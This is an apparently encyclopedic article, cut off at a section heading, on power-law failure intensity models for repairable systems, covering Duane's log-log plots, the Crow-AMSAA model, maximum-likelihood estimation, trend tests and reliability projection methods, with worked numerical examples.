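# Power-law failure intensity: from hardware and software reliability growth to autonomous vehicles and AI agents

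## What a power-law failure intensity is

A power-law failure intensity describes mathematically how often a system fails as it accumulates use, for systems that people repair and return to service. The failure rate is proportional to a power of total operating time, and the exponent determines whether the rate falls, stays level or rises. The model originated in hardware, where failure records from tests of General Electric equipment in the early 1960s formed straight lines when plotted on log-log paper. A US Army statistician developed this pattern into a probability model in the 1970s. Software engineers later adopted it, and many texts now present it as a software model.

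Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, starts from the common definition of a repairable system as one that can be restored to fully satisfactory performance after a failure without replacing the whole system. A car with a broken water pump is repairable in this sense, but a light bulb is not. Time can be measured in operating hours, cycles or kilometres instead of calendar time, and on these scales no time accumulates while the car is in the workshop.

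N(t) is the number of failures a system has had by time t. Its graph rises one step at each failure, and two systems of identical design will have different graphs. The average of N(t) over many similar systems is a smooth curve M(t), the expected number of failures by time t. The slope of M(t) is the failure intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of operating time at a given moment. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this quantity the "repair rate" or the "rate of occurrence of failures".

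The simplest model of such a staircase is the Poisson process with a constant rate λ. Here M(t) = λ·t, the counts in separate periods are independent, and the chance of exactly k failures by time t is e^(−λt)·(λt)^k / k!. A nonhomogeneous Poisson process keeps the independence and lets the rate vary with time. The number of failures between times s and t then has a Poisson distribution with mean M(t) − M(s). To complete the model, someone has to choose a formula for M(t), and the power-law process is the result of one particular choice:

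M(t) = a·t^β

failure intensity = dM/dt = a·β·t^(β−1)

Both a and β are positive. The scale parameter a is the expected number of failures by t = 1. If the shape parameter β is below 1, the intensity falls as use accumulates, so the system is improving. If β is 1, the intensity is constant and the process is an ordinary Poisson process. If β is above 1, the intensity rises and the system is deteriorating. Dividing the intensity by M(t) gives β/t, so the intensity always equals β times the average rate so far, M(t)/t. With β = 0.5, a system at any moment is failing half as often as it has on average since the start.

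Notation varies. NIST's *NHPP power law*, a page of the same handbook, uses b for the exponent, written here as β, and uses β for the growth slope 1 − b, written here as α. A "β of 0.4" can therefore mean an exponent of 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the source.

If M(t) = √t, with t in hours, then a = 1 and β = 0.5. The expected number of failures is 10 by hour 100 and 20 by hour 400, so the first ten take 100 hours and the next ten take 300. The intensity is 0.5/√t, which falls from 0.05 per hour at hour 100 to 0.025 at hour 400, and the mean time between failures rises from 20 hours to 40. If the engineers stop making changes at hour 400, the usual assumption, stated by NIST, is that the intensity stays at 0.025 per hour, because the decline came from their work.

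These are expectations, and a single record can differ widely from them. NIST simulated 13 failures from a power-law process with a = 0.2 and an exponent of 0.4. The ninth failure came at hour 3,427, the tenth at hour 11,871 and the eleventh 107 hours later. The thirteenth came at hour 15,053, by which time the formula gives 9.4 expected failures. An engineer who saw this record in the field would probably look for a cause of the 8,400-hour gap, even though it arose by chance.

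### Intensity and hazard rate

The hazard rate describes things that can fail only once. Suppose a factory runs a large batch of pumps and discards each one when it fails. The hazard rate at hour 1,000 is the rate at which the pumps still running then are failing. In symbols, h(t) = f(t)/(1 − F(t)), where F(t) is the share that has failed by time t and f(t) is the rate at which that share is growing. The denominator excludes the pumps that have already failed. A failure intensity has no such denominator. *Repairable Systems Analysis*, a guide from the reliability software maker ReliaSoft, explains that the chance of a failure in the next short interval is not conditional on the system having had none so far.

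The two formulas can still be identical, depending on what repairs are assumed to do. Let z(t) be the hazard rate for the first failure of a new system. If every repair is minimal, meaning that it returns the system to its condition just before the failure, then the failure doesn't affect what follows, and the intensity at time t is z(t). If every repair instead makes the system as good as new, Lindqvist shows that the rate is z(time since the last failure).

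The √t example shows why the difference between hazard and intensity matters. Its first failure has hazard rate 0.5/√t, so at hour 100 the hazard and the intensity are both 0.05 per hour. The hazard applies only to systems that have run 100 hours without a failure, about one in 22,000, while the intensity applies to all systems, including the typical one, which has failed about ten times. If z(t) stayed the same but each repair restored the system to new, the gaps between failures would average two hours. The expected number of failures would then be roughly 50 by hour 100 and 200 by hour 400, compared with 10 and 20 under minimal repair.

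With a shape below 1, a system's failure rate is highest when it is "as good as new". Ascher (1987), in *Comment on: Sequential Tests of Hypotheses*, objected to modelling repairable equipment with independent Weibull gaps and a shape below 1. In that model the rate jumps back to infinity after every repair, and Ascher called such a system "bad-as-new". Ascher allowed that repairs sometimes set off further failures at once, which gives the jump some basis, but a repair usually replaces only a small part of a system. A goodness-of-fit test is unlikely to expose the problem, because samples in reliability work are small and the Weibull distribution is flexible enough to fit most of them, so the case against the model has to come from knowing what the repairers did.

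Minimal repair does not exactly describe a development test either, because engineers redesign what broke, and this changes how to interpret β. Under strictly minimal repair, a β below 1 can only mean that new systems start out with weak parts that fail early, which ReliaSoft calls infant mortality. In a development test, it is supposed to mean that fixes are working. Both situations can give β = 0.5, and the failure times alone cannot distinguish them.

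### Three things called Weibull

The Weibull distribution describes a single lifetime, so each unit contributes at most one failure. The share of units that have failed by time t is 1 − exp[−(t/η)^k], where k is the shape and η is the scale. In an example from NIST, fuel pumps have k = 1.5 and η = 8,000 hours, and a pump that runs 800 hours a year has about a 30% chance of failing within five years.

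The power-law process describes repeated failures, and it is connected to the Weibull distribution only through the time to the first failure. *Lecture 7* from the University of Liège derives this connection from the chance of no failure by time t, which is exp[−M(t)] in any Poisson process. Here that chance is exp(−a·t^β), the survival curve of a Weibull lifetime with shape β. After a failure at time T, the chance of getting through the next x hours without another is exp{−a·[(T + x)^β − T^β]}, which depends on T. In the √t example, a new system has a 37% chance of getting through its first hour without a failure, and after a failure at hour 100 it has the same chance of getting through the next 21 hours.

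Many authors call the power-law process a "Weibull process" because the time to its first failure has a Weibull distribution. NIST advises against the name, and Dharmadhikari et al. repeat Ascher's 1981 warning about it. Someone who takes the name literally may wrongly treat the gaps between failures as independent Weibull lifetimes, which is the model Ascher objected to.

The finite-failure Weibull model borrows the distribution's formula for yet another purpose. It is a nonhomogeneous Poisson process with

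M(t) = θ1·[1 − exp(−θ2·t^θ3)]

so the expected number of failures levels off at θ1 however long the system runs. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, list it among the standard curves of software reliability and apply it to self-driving cars. It suits a system with a limited stock of faults, each of which disappears for good once someone has found it.

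For small x, 1 − e^(−x) is close to x, so while θ2·t^θ3 is small, M(t) is close to θ1·θ2·t^θ3, which is a power law with a = θ1·θ2 and β = θ3. The approximation gets worse as t grows, because the finite model's intensity, θ1·θ2·θ3·t^(θ3−1)·exp(−θ2·t^θ3), is the power-law intensity multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero. When θ2·t^θ3 reaches 0.1, fewer than a tenth of the eventual failures have happened, and the power law overstates the expected count by about 5% and the intensity by about 11%. The table compares the √t example with a finite model that starts out the same way, with θ1 = 100, θ2 = 0.01 and θ3 = 0.5.

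| Operating hours | θ2·t^θ3 | Expected failures, power law | Expected failures, finite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 20 | 18.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 63.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 100.0 |

At hour 400 the curves are about two failures apart, while a Poisson count with mean 20 has a standard deviation of about 4.5. A single record of that length is therefore hardly enough to distinguish the curves, although their predictions for the distant future are completely different.

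Once the approximation fails, θ3 can't be interpreted as β either. When θ3 is above 1, the finite model's intensity rises to a peak and then falls towards zero, so a system with θ3 = 1.3 may be improving by the end of the record. A system that follows a power law with β = 1.3 gets worse for as long as it runs.

### Time zero and the long run

For β below 1, the exponent β − 1 is negative and the intensity is infinite at t = 0. *Reliability Growth Models*, a chapter of a British defence manual from the Safety and Reliability Society, acknowledges that this is "clearly untrue in practice". This matters less than it may seem, because the expected number of failures stays finite. In the √t example, it is 0.13 for the first minute and 1 for the first hour.

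For test planning, the US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) avoids the singularity by using a constant rate over the first test phase and the power law only afterwards. The constant is chosen to give the same number of failures by the end of that phase as the power law would. With a first phase of 100 hours, the √t system would have a constant rate of 0.1 failures per hour, which would then drop suddenly to 0.05. The handbook attributes the drop to fixes that engineers held back and installed together when the phase ended.

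A more troublesome consequence is that the shape depends on where the clock starts. Suppose the same √t system runs for 100 hours of trials before anyone records its failures. If s is the time in hours since the record began, the expected number of recorded failures is √(100 + s) − 10, which is not a power of s. It gives 1 failure by s = 21 and 10 by s = 300. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.87, so a system with β = 0.5 appears to be barely improving.

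As operating time increases, a falling power-law intensity approaches zero, so the mean time between failures grows without limit. Progress gets steadily slower, though, and in the √t example each tenfold cut in the intensity takes a hundred times as many hours. The expected total number of failures also grows without limit, which must eventually be wrong if the system has a fixed number of faults and each one causes a single failure before it is removed.

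Real programmes have a limit on how reliable a system can become, which the Department of Defense handbook calls the growth potential. It is the mean time between failures that the system would reach if testers found every fault they mean to correct and the fixes worked as well as expected. It equals M_I/(1 − MS·d), where M_I is the initial mean time between failures, MS is the share of the initial failure rate that the programme sets out to correct, and d is the average fraction of a fault's failure rate that a fix removes. With M_I = 10 hours, MS = 0.9 and d = 0.8, the limit is about 36 hours. The √t curve also averages 10 hours between failures over its first 100 hours, but its instantaneous mean time between failures passes 36 hours at about hour 320 and keeps rising. A growth slope that is modest compared with past programmes can therefore lead to a target that the planned fixes could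 never reach.

SARS still defends the model because early results scatter widely anyway and growth often shows no sign of levelling off for several thousand hours. These are fair reasons to fit the curve over a development test, but they don't support extending it far beyond the last recorded failure.

When β is above 1, the power law has the opposite fault, because its intensity starts at zero and rises without limit. In *A bounded intensity process for the reliability of repairable equipment*, Pulcini (2001) points out that repeated repairs sometimes keep the failure rate of ageing equipment below a finite bound. In *A new model for repairable systems with bounded failure intensity*, Pulcini (2005) proposed a replacement that behaves like a power law whose shape parameter falls gradually from 2 to 1 as the system ages, until the failure rate is effectively constant.

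## General Electric's equipment tests and the straight line on log-log paper

J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric in Erie, Pennsylvania, wanted to predict how quickly new equipment would become reliable during development. He described his method in a company report in 1962 and in a short IEEE paper, *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (Duane, 1964). In the paper, he reported that several complex mechanical and electromechanical systems had improved at very similar rates, and proposed using this shared pattern to plan and monitor other programmes. The US National Academies trace reliability growth modelling back to these observations.

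Equipment keeps changing during a development test. Engineers redesign parts that fail, so the early failures belong to a version that no longer exists. RIAC's *Reliability Growth*, a fact sheet from a US defence reliability centre, quotes Duane on the resulting dispute. Designers preferred to ignore any failure they believed they had corrected, while reliability engineers regarded those failures as the only meaningful data. Ignoring them assumes that every fix worked, but averaging them in with the rest treats the equipment as if no fix had worked. Duane treated development as "learning through failures" and looked for a curve that used all the data but allowed for improvement.

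Aircraft manufacturers had already found that the hours of work needed to build a plane fell at a regular rate over a wide range of production, as Hirschmann (1964) explains in *Profit from the Learning Curve*. In the usual form of the learning curve, each doubling of output cuts the labour per plane by the same percentage, which gives a straight line on log-log axes. If the cut is 20%, labour per plane is proportional to output raised to the power −0.32. Duane replaced planes built with operating hours, and labour per plane with failures per hour. The analogy is imperfect because every plane provides a new labour figure but most hours of testing pass without a failure, so he used the average failure rate since the start of each programme.

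Duane had data on five systems, which SARS describes as hydromechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. For each one, he divided the total malfunctions so far by the total operating hours and plotted this average failure rate against those hours on log-log paper. The points lay close to straight lines over several factors of ten in operating time. The lines sloped downwards at roughly 0.4 to 0.5, so each doubling of operating time cut the average failure rate by about 24 to 29%. But in the passage that RIAC quotes, Duane wrote that the reliability of a fully developed design settles at a fairly constant level after some time in service.

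### From the average rate to the current rate

On log-log paper, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 hours is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. This turns a power law into a straight line. If the expected number of failures is M(t) = a·t^β, the cumulative failure rate is

M(t)/t = a·t^(β−1) = a·t^(−α), where α = 1 − β

and taking logarithms gives

log[M(t)/t] = log a − α·log t

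The line has slope −α, where α is called the growth slope. Most engineers now plot the reciprocal, the cumulative mean time between failures, t/M(t) = t^α/a. Its slope is α, so improvement appears as a rising line.

The cumulative figure still includes the failures of older designs, and so it understates how reliable improving equipment has become. Because a power-law intensity is always β, or 1 − α, times the average rate so far, Duane's working rule is:

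current mean time between failures = cumulative mean time between failures / (1 − α)

On log-log paper the current figure forms a second line, parallel to the first and higher by a factor of 1/(1 − α).

To draw the plot from a real record, an engineer replaces M(t) with the number of failures so far. NIST's *Duane plots* gives the example of a 1,500-hour test with failures at hours 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499. The first point has a height of 33/1 = 33 hours, the second 76/2 = 38 and the last 1,499/8 = 187. A least-squares line through all eight points has a slope of 0.49, which puts the current mean time between failures at about 370 hours. NIST prefers a formula from the probability model that Larry Crow later built for the US Army. That formula gives a slope of 0.437 and a current mean time between failures of 333 hours.

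The working rule also holds at any point on a curved plot if α is the local slope, because for any smooth M(t), the slope of log[t/M(t)] against log t is 1 minus the ratio of the current failure rate to the cumulative one. Peck (1985), in *Extension of the Duane Plotting Technique*, used this for the early failures of integrated circuits, whose cumulative plots were curved. Peck argued against forcing such data onto a straight line, because the curvature can show whether reliability is still improving usefully or further effort is about to stop being worthwhile. Jaaskelainen (1982) showed that the Duane plot also bends under a simple pattern of improvement, in which each test in a series has a failure rate that is a constant fraction of the previous one.

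### The slopes that engineers came to expect

NIST's rule of thumb is that virtually all reliability improvement tests have growth slopes between 0.3 and 0.6. A slope of 0.3 suggests a minimally effective test, perhaps with an inexperienced team, and 0.6 is close to the best achieved. SARS gives a general range of 0.35 to 0.5 and recommends 0.4 for planning when nothing more specific is available. RIAC considers slopes of 0.5 or more rare, and warns that a plan with a very high slope may be based on overly optimistic assumptions about fixes.

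The published values are less consistent than these rules suggest. A table in ReliaSoft's *Duane Model* lists twelve slopes, from 0.24 for a computer system to 0.65 for aerospace electronics, and five of them are 0.5 or higher. Two jet engines have slopes of 0.35 and 0.48. Part of the variation depends on which failures are counted. The aerospace electronics have a slope of 0.57 if all malfunctions count, but 0.65 if only "relevant" ones do. The computer system's slope rises from 0.24 to 0.36 with all known failure causes eliminated. In both examples, leaving failures out makes the programme look more successful, which favours the designers' side of the dispute that Duane hoped to settle.

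A small difference in slope can also greatly change how much testing is needed. In an example from SARS, equipment has a cumulative mean time between failures of 60 hours after 100 hours of testing, and the target is a current mean time between failures of 600 hours. Reaching it takes about 9,000 hours of testing if α = 0.4, and 7,600 if α = 0.41. At the ends of NIST's range, the same formula gives about 66,000 hours for α = 0.3 and 1,000 for α = 0.6. ReliaSoft points out that the Duane model has no underlying theory that could supply the slope in advance, so a planner has to take it from earlier programmes and assume that the new one will be similar.

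### What a straight line can prove

Each point on a Duane plot includes all the failures in the points before it. The 21st point, for example, shares 20 of its 21 failures with the 20th, and an unusually early first failure affects every later point. The points therefore tend to form a smooth line even if the failure rate has not followed a power law. Ordinary regression treats their errors as independent, which makes the fit look much more certain than it is. Log-log plots of self-driving car data have the same problem.

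SARS acknowledges that late changes are especially hard to see. Take the system with M(t) = √t, whose failure rate at hour 400 is 0.025 per hour, and suppose that a bad modification then doubles the rate. After another 100 hours, the expected number of failures is 25 instead of 22.4, and the cumulative mean time between failures is 20 hours instead of 22.4. On paper where a factor of ten takes up six centimetres, the last point is three millimetres lower than it would have been, a difference few engineers would notice. SARS recommends also tracking a moving average, which would respond to the doubling much sooner.

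A high correlation does not establish that failures follow a power law either. The eight failures in NIST's example give an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect line, but cumulative counts never fall, so they would correlate strongly with time in almost any record. In *A simple goodness-of-fit test for the power-law process*, Gaudoin, Yang and Xie (2003) plotted the log of the number of failures against the log of time and showed that, for power-law processes, the distribution of R² depends only on the number of failures. An engineer can therefore compare an observed R² with the values that power-law processes produce for the same number of failures. In simulations, the test performed reasonably well compared with more complicated ones.

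NIST describes a straight Duane plot as equivalent to a power-law process, but Rigdon (2002), in *Properties of the Duane plot for repairable systems*, proved that neither implies the other. The equivalence holds for the expected curve M(t), but engineers plot observed failures, whose average slope differs from α near the start. Suppose we average the log-log positions of the first points from many identical systems that follow a power-law process, then of their second points, and so on. The slope from the i-th average point to the next is 1 − β·i·ln(1 + 1/i), which approaches α only as i grows. For the √t system, it is 0.65 between the first two points and 0.52 between the tenth and eleventh. For a system with a constant failure rate, the slope should be zero, but it is 0.31 between the first two points, so a line through the first few failures will tend to show growth where none exists.

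It is also easy to make the opposite error and find a growth slope in data that don't follow a power law. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Jones considers a system with ten early failures by time 6, in addition to a constant rate of 0.5 failures per unit of time. A power law fitted to its cumulative failure rate has a growth slope of 0.50, which would suggest an excellent test programme, although the system hasn't improved since time 6. By time 40 it has had 30 failures, so its cumulative mean time between failures is 1.33. Duane's rule doubles this to estimate a current mean time between failures of 2.67, but the correct value is 2.

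Jones believes that systems in practice usually have a short burst of early failures and then a steady failure rate. In one 56-failure record from a US military handbook, the cumulative rate drops from 1.43 per unit of time at the first failure to 0.147 at the seventh, but is still 0.135 at the fiftieth. Jones examined 14 such handbook records and found that the cumulative rate ended lower than it began in ten and higher in four. That count is weak evidence of growth, because a system with a constant failure rate has its first failure earlier than average about 63% of the time, so the cumulative rate would decline in about nine of 14 such systems. The size of some declines is more convincing. The rate fell by more than 90% in five records, and chance alone would produce a fall that large in only one or two. Some of these systems therefore likely did improve, but comparing the two ends of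 a cumulative curve cannot show whether the improvement followed a power law or stopped early.

Duane proposed a line without a probability model of how failures scatter around it, so he could not calculate error bars or test whether a slope of 0.3 differed from zero. Crow's model later made such calculations possible. If a system with a constant failure rate fails eight times during a fixed test, NIST's formula gives a growth slope of 0.3 or more 22% of the time, and 0.437 or more 7% of the time. A company that ran such tests on a dozen products that were not improving could expect two or three of them to reach NIST's typical range. Estimates of current reliability are similarly uncertain. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* analyses a 1,500-hour test with ten failures and estimates the final mean time between failures at 310 hours, with an 80% confidence interval from 158 to 549 hours, assuming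 that the power law is correct.

### Where the clock starts

A late start to the clock distorts the growth slope even in a long record. If the records of the √t system begin only at hour 100, the expected count is 10 failures after 300 recorded hours and 30 after 1,500. The count has tripled while the time has grown fivefold, so the apparent shape parameter is

β = ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68

instead of 0.5, and the growth slope is 0.32 instead of 0.5. By NIST's rule of thumb, a strong programme now looks minimally effective, although the engineers did exactly the same work. The error gets smaller as the record gets longer, but slowly. Growth slopes from different programmes are therefore comparable only if their clocks started at about the same stage of development.

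A late start distorts the estimate of a system's current reliability less than the estimate of how fast it has improved. After 1,500 recorded hours, the cumulative mean time between failures is 50 hours. Dividing by 0.68 gives an estimate of 73 hours for the current value, while the true value is 80.

Discarding early data can cause a similar error. SARS advises starting the plot at about 100 hours because the first few points scatter so much, but it says to count all failures from time zero. If an engineer keeps the original clock for the √t system but leaves out the ten failures from the first 100 hours, the count is 10 at hour 400 and 30 at hour 1,600. The apparent β is then 0.79 and the growth slope is 0.21, which is below NIST's usual range.

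In planning, the starting point matters even more, because planners have no later failure data to correct a bad guess. Suppose two planners expect an initial mean time between failures of 10 hours and a growth slope of 0.5, but one assigns the initial value to hour 1 and the other to hour 100. At 2,000 hours, the first forecasts a cumulative mean time between failures of 447 hours and the second forecasts 45.

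## The US Army's statistical model for development tests

Larry Crow, a statistician at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), developed a probability model for Duane's line in the early 1970s. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* lists an AMSAA report by Crow from August 1972. Crow followed it with a longer treatment of repairable systems in 1974 and a method for confidence intervals in 1977. Engineers now call his model the AMSAA model or the Crow-AMSAA model.

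In the Department of Defense handbook's account, Crow starts with a test that engineers interrupt to change the design. Between changes the design is fixed, so the failure intensity is constant and failures follow a homogeneous Poisson process. Each successful change lowers the intensity, so it falls in steps over the test. Failure counts in separate periods are still independent, so the complete test is a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. Crow then replaces the steps with the smooth curve a·β·t^(β−1), which makes the expected cumulative failure rate follow Duane's line, with β = 1 − α. Only this last step needs a power law, which Crow chose because it matched Duane's data.

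The Department of Defense published the model in its Military Handbook 189 in February 1981, and the International Electrotechnical Commission later included it in the standard IEC 61164. *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a manual page for the statistical software JMP, still cites the 1981 edition of the handbook for the model that JMP fits.

### Estimating the curve from failure times

Suppose a test runs for a fixed time T and the system fails n times, at t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. In a Poisson process, the chance of a failure in a very short interval around tᵢ is the intensity at tᵢ times the length of the interval. The chance of no failures at any other time is e^(−M(T)). Multiplying these together and leaving out the interval lengths, which do not depend on a or β, gives the likelihood of the record:

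L = aⁿ·βⁿ·(t₁·t₂·…·tₙ)^(β−1)·exp(−a·T^β)

The maximum-likelihood estimates are the values of a and β that make L as large as possible. It is easier to work with the logarithm, which peaks at the same place:

ln L = n·ln a + n·ln β + (β − 1)·Σ ln tᵢ − a·T^β

At the peak, the slope in each direction is zero. Differentiating with respect to a gives n/a = T^β, so a·T^β = n, which means that the fitted curve passes exactly through the observed count at the end of the test. Differentiating with respect to β gives

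n/β + Σ ln tᵢ − a·T^β·ln T = 0

Replacing a·T^β with n turns the last two terms into −Σ ln(T/tᵢ), and the estimates are

β̂ = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

â = n / T^β̂

β̂ is 1 divided by the average of ln(T/t). If the failure rate is constant, that average is about 1. Early failures have large values of ln(T/t), so a record with most of its failures near the start gives a β̂ below 1.

Take a 1,000-hour test with five failures:

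| Failure time t (hours) | T/t | ln(T/t) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5.30 |
| 40 | 25 | 3.22 |
| 110 | 9.09 | 2.21 |
| 280 | 3.57 | 1.27 |
| 600 | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| Sum | | 12.51 |

Then β̂ = 5/12.51 = 0.40 and â = 5/1,000^0.40 = 0.32. The average failure rate over the test is 0.005 per hour, or one failure every 200 hours. The current intensity is β̂ times this average rate, or 0.002 per hour, which gives a current mean time between failures of 500 hours.

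The failure at hour 5 accounts for 42% of the sum because the logarithm gives early failures more weight. If it had happened at hour 1 instead, β̂ would be 0.35 and the estimated mean time between failures at hour 1,000 would be 565 hours. That four-hour change on the first day would raise the estimate for a much later design by 13%.

When several prototypes run at once, the engineer adds up their operating hours at each failure and records the total as the failure time. In an example from ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, one unit runs for 100 hours and another for 125. When the second unit fails at 15 hours, both have run for 15 hours, so the failure is recorded at 30 hours. When it fails at 110 hours, the failure is recorded at 210 hours, because the first unit stopped at 100. Adding the hours makes sense only if the prototypes always have the same design, so a fix to one must also be made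 to the others.

### How much five failures can show

Given that a power-law process has failed n times by time T, the values of (tᵢ/T)^β for the individual failures are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so 2β·Σ ln(T/tᵢ) has a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom and a mean of 2n. The interval, the small-sample correction and the trend test are all derived from this result.

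With 10 degrees of freedom, a chi-squared variable lies between 3.25 and 20.48 in 95% of cases. In the example, 2·Σ ln(T/tᵢ) is 25.02, so the 95% interval for β runs from 3.25/25.02 to 20.48/25.02, or 0.13 to 0.82. ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds* credits Crow with bounds of this kind. The corresponding interval for the growth slope is 0.18 to 0.87, which includes all the slopes the Department of Defense reports for past programmes with systems that run by time or distance (0.23 to 0.53). The five failures are good evidence that the system improved, but they cannot show whether it improved slowly or unusually fast.

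β̂ is also too high on average, by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is 25% for five failures. Multiplying by (n − 1)/n removes the bias and gives 0.32. If the test stops at the nth failure instead of a fixed time, the factor is (n − 2)/n. It would be a mistake to carry this correction over to the mean time between failures, which depends on 1/β. In a test of fixed length, 1/β̂ is already correct on average for a given number of failures, and using the corrected β would raise the estimate from 500 hours to 625.

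The test for a trend starts by assuming that the intensity is constant, so β = 1. Under that assumption, 2·Σ ln(T/tᵢ) has a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. An unusually large value suggests reliability growth, and an unusually small one deterioration. In the example, the value is 25.02, where 10 would be typical. A system with constant intensity would produce a value at least that large only 0.5% of the time.

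Minitab's *What is a trend test?* recommends the constant-rate model when the test finds no trend, because it is simpler. This is a sensible default, but with few failures the test can easily miss real reliability growth. If the true β is 0.5, a one-sided 5% test on five failures detects the improvement only about half the time.

The same test casts doubt on the Department of Defense handbook's description of growth in one example as small but statistically significant. In that example, 56 failures over 400 hours give β̂ = 0.93. The chi-squared value is 120.8, compared with an expected 112 if there were no growth, and a system that was not improving would do at least that well in about 27% of tests.

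The current mean time between failures is harder to estimate precisely than β. Dividing the 200-hour average by the limits of the interval for β gives a range from 244 to 1,541 hours, which is too narrow because it leaves out the chance variation in the number of failures. Crow's tables account for both this variation and the uncertainty in β. In ReliaSoft's *Test-Fix-Test Data Reference Example*, which reproduces one of Crow's cases, 23 failures give a current estimate of 52.7 hours, with an 80% interval from 35.6 to 82.9 hours. Even with that many failures and a modest confidence level, the upper limit is more than twice the lower one.

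All of these calculations take the power law for granted. The Cramér–von Mises test checks it by converting each failure time to (t/T)^β̄, where β̄ is the corrected estimate, and comparing the results with evenly spaced positions between 0 and 1:

C² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(tᵢ/T)^β̄ − (2i − 1)/(2n)]²

The five failure times convert to 0.18, 0.36, 0.49, 0.67 and 0.85, and the evenly spaced positions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. C² is 0.031, well below the critical value of 0.160 that ReliaSoft gives for five failures at the 10% level, so the record is compatible with a power law.

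With so few failures, a passing result does little more than rule out gross departures from the curve. Suppose the failures had come at hours 20, 40, 60, 80 and 600, as they might if one bad part failed every 20 hours until someone replaced it with a better one at hour 80. The failure intensity would have dropped once and then stayed level, with no continuing growth in reliability. But C² would be 0.128, which still passes, and the fitted power law would give a β of 0.39 and a current mean time between failures of 519 hours.

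### What has to stay the same during a test

Calling a β below 1 "growth" credits the engineers with the decline in failures. Quanterion's *Models Commonly Used to Measure Reliability Growth* notes that growth within a test phase requires at least some fixes to go in as failures occur. Test conditions also have to stay steady. Otherwise, a change in how hard people use the system looks like a change in the system itself.

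A tank might average 0.02 failures per hour on rough ground and 0.01 on roads, with no improvements made during the test. If it spends 500 hours on rough ground and then 500 on roads, the expected failures give a β of about 0.81, which looks like modest reliability growth. Reversing the order gives a β of about 1.30, and the tank seems to be wearing out. Crow later proposed dividing the test into intervals that each match the conditions of a typical mission. In the Department of Defense handbook's tank example, each interval has the same mix of terrain and rate of cannon fire as a typical mission. Analysing the failures by interval then averages out the differences in difficulty.

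Temporary fixes create a similar problem. Engineers sometimes keep a prototype running with a modification that the production version will not have. Because the modification prevents failures during the test, it lowers β and makes the estimate too favourable to the production design.

### When fixes wait until the end of a phase

In the ideal test for Crow's model, engineers stop at every failure and correct its cause before resuming. The Department of Defense considers this impractical in most situations. Testers usually repair the system and continue, and engineers install some or all of the fixes during a break between phases. Reliability then jumps, which a smooth curve cannot represent.

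Suppose a system fails 0.02 times per hour for 500 hours, engineers then install all their fixes at once, and it fails 0.005 times per hour for another 500 hours. The true mean time between failures at the end of the test is 200 hours. Fitting a power law to the expected failures over both phases gives β ≈ 0.71 and an estimate of about 113 hours, because the curve spreads the sudden improvement over the whole test. Fitting only the first phase gives β = 1 and an estimate of 50 hours, which is correct for the original design but may be out of date by the time anyone reads it, because the fixes may already be installed.

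In such cases, CSIAC (2013), a US defence information centre, advises against using the fitted curve to assess the latest design or to extrapolate, and suggests a projection method instead. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* explains that demonstrated reliability describes the configuration at the end of a test, while projected reliability also allows for fixes made afterwards.

An older way to make a projection was to discount past failures. For each fault, engineers judged what fraction of its failure rate the fix would remove. If a fault had caused two failures and its fix was judged 67% effective, those failures counted as 0.66 of a failure. The Department of Defense handbook applies this method to a simulated 400-hour test with 42 failures. Ten came from faults that engineers would leave alone, and 32 came from 16 faults they would fix. Discounting reduces the 32 to 7.82, for a total of 17.82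 failures. The projected mean time between failures is therefore 22.4 hours, compared with 9.5 hours without the fixes.

This is too optimistic because some correctable faults have not appeared yet, and engineers can't fix faults they don't know about. The discount covers those faults anyway. For example, a rare fault might cause a failure in one test out of ten, an average of a tenth of a failure per test. If engineers discount that failure whenever it occurs, they reduce the fault's average contribution as though they had fixed it in all ten tests. The 22.4 hours is therefore an estimate of the growth potential, the limit that the system would reach if testers found every correctable fault.

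Crow's projection model, from the early 1980s, adds back what the discount wrongly removed. It fits a second power law to only the first appearance of each correctable fault. For the 16 first appearances, β̂ is 0.80, so at hour 400 new faults are appearing at a rate of 16·0.80/400 = 0.032 per hour. This is also the combined failure rate of the faults still hidden, since each new fault is one of them. The fixes are 72% effective on average, so the discount had removed 72% of this rate, or 0.023 per hour. Adding it back raises the projected failure rate from 0.045 to 0.068 per hour and lowers the mean time between failures to 14.8 hours, about a third less than the simple method's estimate.

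Crow's projection also depends less on the engineers' judgement of how well the fixes work. Average fix effectiveness in the Army's past programmes ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. If all 16 fixes had the higher value instead of the lower, Crow's projection would rise from 12.7 to 15.6 hours, while the simple method's estimate would rise from 16.4 to 27.0 hours. Better fixes help less in Crow's calculation because they don't affect the faults that remain hidden.

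The original projection works only if engineers delay all fixes until the end of the phase. In 2004 Crow extended it to programmes where they make some fixes during the test and delay others. The handbook illustrates the extension with the 56-failure record, whose growth was hard to distinguish from chance. The ordinary model puts the mean time between failures at 7.7 hours when the test ends, and the extended model projects 10.8 hours after the delayed fixes. Engineers must choose which fixes to delay without regard to when the faults appeared. If they correct early faults at once and delay fixes for later ones, the first appearances of the delayed faults will no longer reflect how quickly new ones are turning up.

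The extended model also contradicts itself, as the Department of Defense acknowledges. It assumes that faults left uncorrected during the test cause failures at a constant rate, but its power law for the total failure rate falls towards zero. In the 56-failure example, these faults cause 0.105 of the estimated 0.130 failures per hour at the end of the test. The fitted curve would drop below 0.105 at around hour 7,200, after which the total failure rate would be lower than the rate from the uncorrected faults alone. This matters little for a projection at hour 400.

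### The 2015 review of growth models in defence

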